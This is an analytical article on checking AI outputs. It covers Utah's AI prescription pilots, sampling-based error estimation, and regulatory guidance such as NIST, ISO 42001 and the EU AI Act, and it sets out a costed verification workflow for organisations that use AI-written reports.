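Nolla's chief medical adviser, Zaid Fadul, says in KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments* that the company tested more than 10,000 cases before the launch. If a test of that size found no errors, it would imply an error rate of at most about 0.03%, but Fadul gives no figure. A test on earlier cases may also be easier than real use, in which patients take their own photographs and may leave things out of their history.

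### How slowly a small sample finds errors

The size of Nolla's monthly sample depends on how many patients sign up. Suppose, purely for illustration, that the AI writes 200 prescriptions a week and a doctor checks a random 20 of them. The chance of finding at least one error in a week would be:

| True error rate | Doctor notices every error | Doctor notices 70% of errors |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 2% | 1% |
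| 1% | 18% | 13% |
| 5% | 64% | 51% |
| 10% | 88% | 77% |

Doctors checking the sample would soon notice a serious breakdown, but they could miss a 1% error rate for months. At that rate, a doctor who notices every error would need 15 weeks to have a 95% chance of finding one, and a doctor who notices 70% of errors would need 22 weeks. By then, the AI would have written 4,400 prescriptions, about 44 of them wrong.

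Nolla's doctors will also review every case with an escalation or a side effect. This is a good way to find errors, but these cases are more likely than a random case to contain one, so the company should keep them out of its estimate of the overall error rate.

### When the count has to start again

Five hundred good decisions by one version of a model are weak evidence about the next version, which may make different mistakes. Doctronic plans to use clinical outcomes in training its AI and to update its safety settings regularly. These changes may improve the system, but they make the earlier reviews less relevant. The review stages are based on the number of patients since the start of the pilot, and there is no new round of approvals after an update.

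A company that starts again can avoid repeating some of the work by running saved cases through the new version and having doctors review only the decisions that changed. It would still need some new cases to test how the new version handles situations the saved ones don't include.

The count also has to start again when a new group of patients is added. Fadul hopes to offer the acne service from the age of 13, but the pilot admits only adults, so even a perfect record would include no teenagers. Some groups within the pilot may also be too small to show how often errors occur. If 30 of the first 500 patients have dark skin and the doctors find no errors among them, the error rate for that group could still be about 10%.

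Doctronic's first 250 patients average only 1.3 per drug across its list of 192, and many drugs probably had none. *The Chatbot Will See You Now*, by the American law firm Dinsmore, says instead that doctors must check the first 250 renewals in each class of drug. The list has nine classes, so this would mean 2,250 checks. It would be a much better test, because common drugs, such as those for high blood pressure, could not use up the checks meant for blood thinners.

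### Objections from doctors and pharmacists

In April 2026 the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) wrote to the AI office to object to Doctronic's pilot. Eleven of its 14 members signed the letter, according to the state's reply the next day, *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (Utah Department of Commerce, 2026). *Utah's AI prescription pilot alarms its medical board* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the board wanted the pilot halted. The board also complained that it had learned of the agreement too late. With earlier notice, its doctors could have helped set the pass marks that Doctronic's plan lacks. Zach Boyd, who runs the AI office, told KSL that board members did help develop Nolla's pilot.

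Another objection, quoted in the pharmacy magazine Drug Topics (2026), is that Doctronic's AI cannot measure a patient's blood pressure before renewing lisinopril, a blood-pressure drug, whereas a pharmacist can. More reviews would not solve this problem, because if a patient's blood pressure is dangerously high and the record doesn't show it, a doctor who reads the same record will also approve the renewal. Reviews at every stage catch almost none of these errors, so reviews that find no errors are almost no evidence that these errors are absent.

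Doctronic replies in its plan that doctors often renew prescriptions without contacting the patient. In its *Policy Memorandum* (2026), the AI office considered whether the pilot should require access to the patient's health record and compared the benefits with the information available in ordinary renewals. This comparison is a fair way to judge whether patients are worse off than before. But if doctors and the AI both lack the information, their agreement can't show that a renewal is safe.

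Eric Bressman, a doctor at the University of Pennsylvania, objects that Utah has in effect given a medical licence to something that isn't human. Sunil reports that Bressman and other experts don't necessarily oppose AI prescribing but want standards as rigorous as those for doctors. The staged plan resembles medical training, in which doctors gain independence gradually, but a trainee spends years under supervision, while Nolla's first two stages could take 12 weeks. In October 2026, the American Medical Association released its own framework for governing AI agents, according to *AMA releases governance framework for agentic AI in healthcare* (Vaidya, 2026).

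The companies and the state argue that delay also harms patients. In Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*, Doctronic's co-founder Matt Pavelle says 125,000 Americans die preventable deaths each year because they don't take their medication as prescribed. Boyd points to long waits and a shortage of health workers, and told Managed Healthcare Executive (2026) that regulators risk getting stuck because regulation moves slowly. Easier renewals could well help, but people stop taking medication for many reasons, so the number of deaths doesn't show how many the pilot could prevent. To weigh the benefits against the errors, the state would need to know how often doctors make mistakes in similar cases and how many of the pilot's patients would otherwise have gone without treatment.

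### Results so far

Deseret News (2026) reported Doctronic's statement that its system matches doctors' treatment plans 99% of the time. This figure, the company's best known, predates the pilot and comes from a study of 500 urgent-care consultations, not renewals. Pavelle co-wrote the study. The AI's treatment plan aligned with the doctor's in 99.2% of cases, but its leading diagnosis matched in only 81%, so in at least 18% of cases the plans counted as aligned even though the diagnoses differed. That can be reasonable, since different illnesses may need the same treatment, but agreement on treatment plans is little evidence that the AI can tell when a patient should stop taking a drug.

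The agreement rates in Doctronic's monthly reports would be better evidence. The company also has to share its benchmark results with the medical board, and outsiders may be able to get some of the state's records under Utah's public-records law.

No results from Nolla's pilot appear to be public yet. Its first stage must last at least four weeks and its second at least eight, so doctors have to keep reviewing every case until at least 28 December 2026. Meanwhile, Utah expanded the programme in October by approving three new health pilots that could eventually provide care plans and medication without human review (Vaidya, 2026, *Utah approves slew of health AI pilots for drug management, women's health*).

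## A verification workflow for an organisation

Utah's regulators knew where AI was prescribing and agreed the stages of checking in advance. Most organisations start with less information and less of a plan. Their staff use AI for many kinds of work, sometimes without permission, and nobody has time to check all of it. In the workflow below, the organisation checks most closely the claims that could do the most damage and estimates how many errors remain in the others. Most of the steps respond to a failure in one of the earlier cases, but nobody has measured how well they work together.

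### Who does each step and who checks it

Suppose a purchasing team uses AI to write 200 reports a month about its company's suppliers. Managers rely on the reports when they decide whether to pay a supplier or renew a contract.

| Step | Who does it | Evidence it leaves | Who checks that it happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. List where AI output enters decisions | Heads of department | A dated list of decisions, tools and people responsible | Internal auditors compare it with network and purchasing records |
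| 2. Rank the uses by harm and reversibility | The manager responsible for each decision | A ranking with reasons | A risk manager ranks a few uses without seeing the original ranking |
| 3. Write the criteria | The same manager, with a subject expert | Dated criteria | Internal auditors confirm that the criteria are older than the reports |
| 4. Record the model version, prompt, sources and edits | Software, with the report's author adding what it misses | A log that neither the author nor the AI can alter | A records manager retrieves a few logs at random |
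| 5. Run automatic checks | The data team | Lists of passes, failures and claims the software could not check | Internal auditors run the checks on reports with known errors |
| 6. Check the claims on which the decision depends | A competent reviewer who did not write the report | A verdict and a source for each claim | Another reviewer repeats some checks without seeing the verdicts |
| 7. Check a random sample of the rest | The data team draws the sample, and reviewers check it | The method of drawing, the claims drawn and the results | Internal auditors draw the sample again by the same method |
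| 8. Log errors, correct affected documents and change the process | The manager responsible for the decision | An error log, corrected reports and a list of who received them | Internal auditors trace a few errors to every affected document |

Without the last column, the workflow would be another form of self-attestation. A small company with no internal auditors can ask another department to do this work or hire an outsider. ISO/IEC's *Information technology* (2023), the AI management standard known as 42001, allows an outside party to conduct an organisation's internal audit.

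### Finding the uses and setting the criteria

The list should start from decisions, because a list of approved tools can miss most of what people use. The Auditor General of Ontario found that the provincial government had approved one generative AI website, Microsoft Copilot Chat, but that it accounted for only 6% of staff's use of popular generative AI sites from April to August 2025. The government had also not decided who would track AI projects after approving them, so even a complete list could soon have been out of date.

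Network records can show visits to AI websites, but not what people do on their own phones, so managers also have to ask how their staff prepared recent documents. AI features inside ordinary office software are easy to overlook. NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2024), a voluntary guide to generative AI from the US standards agency, suggests stating in a policy which of these features can be left off the organisation's list of AI systems. For the systems on the list, it suggests recording the version of the underlying model, known problems and who is responsible for oversight.

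To rank the uses, a manager asks what would happen if someone acted on a false statement, and how much of the damage a later correction could undo. A wrong date in a meeting summary takes a minute to fix, but a supplier could lose its contract over a wrong delivery record, and the company may be unable to reverse that after signing with a competitor. The same tool can write both documents, so the manager has to rank uses rather than products. If the harm would be serious and hard to undo, a person should finish checking before anyone acts. Review afterwards, as in the later stages of Utah's pilot, suits mistakes that are easy to reverse.

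The criteria for the supplier reports might require the amount owed to match the ledger to the cent and the delivery rate to match the warehouse's records to the nearest percentage point. They should also list what every report must include, such as any open safety complaint, so that a reviewer can check whether the AI left anything out. They should give the error rate at which the team stops issuing reports or checks more of them.

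Qian and Ge recommend declaring such rules before the audit begins, including which evidence counts and how much remaining risk is acceptable. Two auditors may disagree about a report because only one accepts a supplier's own delivery figures. Written rules make it clear why they disagree and prevent the team from relaxing its standards after seeing the results.

### Recording and checking the reports

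The log should contain the AI's original draft as well as the final report. An auditor can then compare the two to tell whether the AI or a person introduced an error, which nobody could do for many of West Midlands Police's claims. The team should keep the log for as long as people may rely on the report. If a report supports a two-year contract and the team deletes the log after six months, an auditor will have little to examine if a dispute arises in the second year.

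An organisation can have a log retention policy without having the logs. The IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, says medium-sized companies often can't show that their policies cover a particular AI system, or that anyone knows how to retrieve its logs. An organisation can test both by retrieving a few logs at random.

Automatic checks come next because they take little effort to run. Software can recalculate totals, compare amounts with the ledger, and check that references exist. It should list anything it could not check, so that nobody assumes an unread file is correct.

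A reviewer then checks the claims that would change the decision if they were false. In a supplier report, these might be the amount owed, the delivery rate and the date the contract ends. To reduce automation bias, the reviewer can look up the amount owed in the ledger and enter it before seeing the AI's figure. Software can then compare the two.

The company can measure the reviewer's detection rate by planting errors. Planted errors can be easier to spot than real ones, so Qian and Ge suggest testing checkers on naturally occurring errors as well. They also suggest including documents without errors and reporting false alarms separately.

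When someone finds an error in a report, the team needs to correct the report and also deal with the cause. ISO/IEC 42001 defines corrective action as eliminating the cause of a failure and preventing it from happening again. If the AI took a delivery rate from last year's spreadsheet, the team needs to find every report that used the spreadsheet, tell the managers who received them, and remove the file from the AI's sources. This is much faster if the log records the sources used for each report.

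### What current guidance asks for

The NIST guide comes closest to requiring an output audit. It suggests comparing a system's output with ground truth, documenting how staff check facts, and reviewing sources and citations before deployment and during use. It warns against judging a system from narrow or anecdotal tests, but organisations set their own thresholds, so a company could follow the guide while accepting a high error rate. The guide also suggests recording when people override the AI, which is useful but can't count the errors that nobody noticed.

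ISO/IEC 42001 sets requirements for a management system, meaning an organisation's policies, roles and processes for handling AI. It covers risk assessment, monitoring, internal audits and corrective action, but "avoids specific guidance on management processes". In a table comparing its own framework with the final draft of the standard, NIST also points to provisions on event logs and on verifying and validating AI systems. A certificate can therefore be good evidence that a company has procedures, but not that the amount owed in a particular report is correct.

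*AI Output* (Hom, 2026), an article on the website of the Institute of Internal Auditors' magazine, suggests a quick check for low-stakes internal work and a careful review whenever output goes into an important decision or a final audit report. Hom tests the output directly by opening every source the AI cites and recalculating any number that matters. Hom also asks the AI about its assumptions and sometimes compares answers from several AI tools. These last two steps can suggest what to check, but they are weak evidence that an answer is right, because a model's account of itself may be false and different models can share a mistake. The article gives Hom's personal view, not the institute's official guidance.

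The EU AI Act is binding, but its duties on human oversight and logs cover only high-risk systems and do not apply yet. An amendment passed in July 2026, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), sets two starting dates:

- 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as remote biometric identification
- 2 August 2028 for AI in products covered by the EU safety laws listed in Annex I

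Advice that still gives August 2026 as the deadline is out of date. The rules will apply to high-risk systems put on the market before the relevant date only if their design later changes significantly. Such systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design does not change. The purchasing team's reports would probably not count as high-risk.

*Article 26*, which the European Commission publishes online, sets out the AI Act's main duties for organisations that use high-risk systems. They must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and support those people. They must also monitor the system, keep the logs under their control for at least six months, and suspend use if they have reason to think the system presents a risk. The IAPP notes that an organisational chart does not prove oversight. An auditor would want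 to know the reviewer's name, what the reviewer may decide and what triggers an intervention, and to see a record of what happened.

The European Commission's *Article 14* requires suppliers to design these systems so that overseers can understand their limits, override their output, stop them, and "remain aware" of automation bias. Awareness may not be enough, since doctors in Pakistan who had been trained in AI still did worse when ChatGPT's advice contained errors. The article requires two people to verify a result separately only for certain kinds of biometric identification, with exceptions for police and border authorities.

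The same amendment weakened a duty that already applies to organisations using AI of any kind. They previously had to ensure that their staff had sufficient AI literacy but, according to the European Union, now have to take measures to support its development.

| Guidance | Status | Tests of whether outputs are true | Tests of whether procedures exist |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIST guide | Voluntary | Comparison with ground truth, fact-checking, review of citations | List of systems, thresholds, retention of test records, reviews after incidents |
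| ISO/IEC 42001 | Voluntary | Verification and validation of the AI system | Policies, roles, risk assessment, internal audit, corrective action |
| Hom | Personal advice | Opening sources, recalculating figures | None |
| EU AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 | Law for high-risk systems from December 2027 | None directly | Competent overseers, monitoring, logs, incident reports |

None of the four sets a minimum detection rate for human reviewers. A company could probably satisfy all of them with a qualified reviewer who misses half the errors.

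### Spending 80 hours on 6,000 claims

Each of the purchasing team's 200 reports contains 30 claims, for a total of 6,000 a month. If checking one claim takes four minutes, checking them all takes 400 hours. The team has 80 hours, which is enough for 1,200 claims.

The organisation checks the three most important claims in each report, or 600 in total. It then checks another 600 drawn at random from the remaining 5,400. Suppose the reviewers find 12 errors in this random sample, or 2%. At that rate, the 5,400 claims contain about 108 errors. The reviewers correct the 12 they found, so about 96 remain among the 4,800 unchecked claims. Each report has an average of 24 unchecked claims, so if errors are independent, about 38% of the reports contain at least one remaining error (1 − 0.98²⁴).

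The estimate of 96 is rough because it comes from only 12 errors. The 95% confidence interval for the error rate runs from about 1.1% to 3.5%, so the true number could be anywhere from about 50 to 170.

Reviewers also miss errors. If a test with planted errors shows that they catch 60%, then the sample contained about 20 errors rather than the 12 they found, and the 5,400 claims contained about 180. Correcting those 12 leaves about 168, with a range of roughly 90 to 300. Even this range is too narrow, because the 60% is also an estimate.

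The important claims need the same adjustment. If the reviewers catch 60% of errors and find 18 among those 600 claims, there were 30 errors, and 12 remain. These 12 could easily do more harm than the other 168.

The error log can help the team reduce these numbers without checking everything. Suppose 9 of the 12 errors in the sample came from one table that the AI often misreads. By the simple estimate, that table accounts for about 81 of the 108 errors. The team could look for the 72 or so outside the sample by checking only the claims taken from that table, then change how the AI reads it.

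The 80 hours cover only the checking. If choosing the three important claims takes two minutes per report, that adds almost seven hours a month. Planting errors, maintaining the logs and correcting reports also take time.

### When a check pays for itself

A check is worth making if it costs less than the loss it can be expected to prevent:

cost of the check < probability of an error × detection rate × loss from the error

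Suppose a reviewer costs $60 an hour, so a four-minute check costs $4. The losses below and the software's detection rate and cost are invented, but the other figures come from the example.

| Check | Probability of an error | Detection rate | Loss from an error | Expected saving | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer checks the amount owed | 5% | 60% | $5,000 | $150 | $4 |
| Reviewer checks the supplier's address | 3.3% | 60% | $50 | $1 | $4 |
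| Software checks the supplier's address | 3.3% | 30% | $50 | $0.50 | $0.01 |

The reviewer should check the amount owed but leave the address to the software, even though the software catches only half as many errors.

The team can use this rule without estimating the error probability and the detection rate separately, because their product is the share of checks that find an error, which the team can get from its log. In the random sample this share was 2%, so a $4 check pays for itself if an error would cost more than $200.

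The loss should include only what the check can prevent. If the company has already paid the supplier and can recover half the money, finding the error saves only that half. The rule leaves out the cost of investigating false alarms, and it is hard to apply when the harm is an injury or an unfair dismissal, because people disagree about what value to give the loss.

The random sample costs $2,400 and corrects 12 errors worth $50 each, or $600 in total, so this rule alone would not justify it. The sample is still useful because the team can use the estimate to judge whether the unchecked claims are safe to use, and can follow up leads such as the misread table.

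A second reading of the important claims looks much better. After the first reading, 2% of them are still wrong. If a second reviewer also catches 60% of the errors, each check costs $4 and saves an expected $60. Rereading all 600 claims would take 40 hours, cost $2,400, and prevent about $36,000 in losses. The real saving would be smaller, because two reviewers tend to miss some of the same errors, but the team has a good case for asking for more hours. If it can't get them, it could halve the random sample and use the 20 hours freed to reread half the important claims. The sample would then give a less precise estimate. With 6 errors in 300 claims, the confidence interval would run from about 0.9% to 4.3%.

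### When checking uses up the time AI saves

A common objection is that careful checking takes as much time as AI saves. In the example, checking all 30 claims in a report would take two hours, which would cancel out a saving of two hours in writing. The 80-hour budget allows 24 minutes of checking per report, so the team gains time only if the AI saves more than 24 minutes on each one.

Evidence from real work supports the objection in some settings. In the American study, less than a minute of extra checking per note could cancel the time that AI scribes saved doctors. Some journalists in the broadcasters' test reported that one answer could take several hours to check.

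In the Swedish breast-screening trial, by contrast, AI cut radiologists' reading work by almost half. The radiologists had the evidence in front of them, and the AI's risk scores showed which scans needed a second reader. Checking office documents is likely to save time when the source is similarly easy to reach and most documents need little attention. But these studies cover very different kinds of work, and none measured the total time an office spends writing, checking and correcting reports.

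Time is also only part of the cost. Suppose a report takes three hours to write by hand and one hour with AI, and that a month of handwritten reports contains 5 important errors and 100 minor ones. With the same invented losses as before, the monthly costs are:

| | By hand, unchecked | By hand, important claims checked once | AI, 80 hours of checking | AI, 120 hours of checking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
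| Writing | $36,000 | $36,000 | $12,000 | $12,000 |
| Checking | $0 | $2,400 | $4,800 | $7,200 |
| Important errors that remain | $25,000 | $10,000 | $60,000 | $24,000 |
| Minor errors that remain | $5,000 | $5,000 | $8,400 | $8,400 |
| Total | $66,000 | $53,400 | $85,200 | $51,600 |

With 80 hours of checking, AI saves $24,000 in writing time but is still the most expensive option, because 12 important errors remain. The second reading of the important claims makes AI the cheapest option. But its cost advantage over human-written reports nearly disappears if someone checks those reports too. A company that compares checked AI reports with unchecked human ones will therefore overestimate what AI saves.

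An organisation will probably spend less without AI when almost every claim is important, or when a reviewer has to read everything the author would have read anyway. It may also spend less without AI if it produces only a few reports a year, because writing criteria, setting up logs and testing reviewers costs nearly as much for ten reports as for a thousand. If no independent evidence exists, as with a phone call that nobody recorded, checking afterwards cannot replace notes from someone who was there.

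Ordinary software can do some of the work instead of a person or a language model. In its framework, NIST asks organisations to consider "viable non-AI alternative systems, approaches, or methods". The purchasing team could have ordinary software copy the amount owed, the delivery rate and the contract date from the company's databases, and use AI only for the surrounding text. Someone would still have to test the software and make sure the databases are right, but the AI could no longer get those three figures wrong, and the reviewers could spend most of their 40 hours on other claims.
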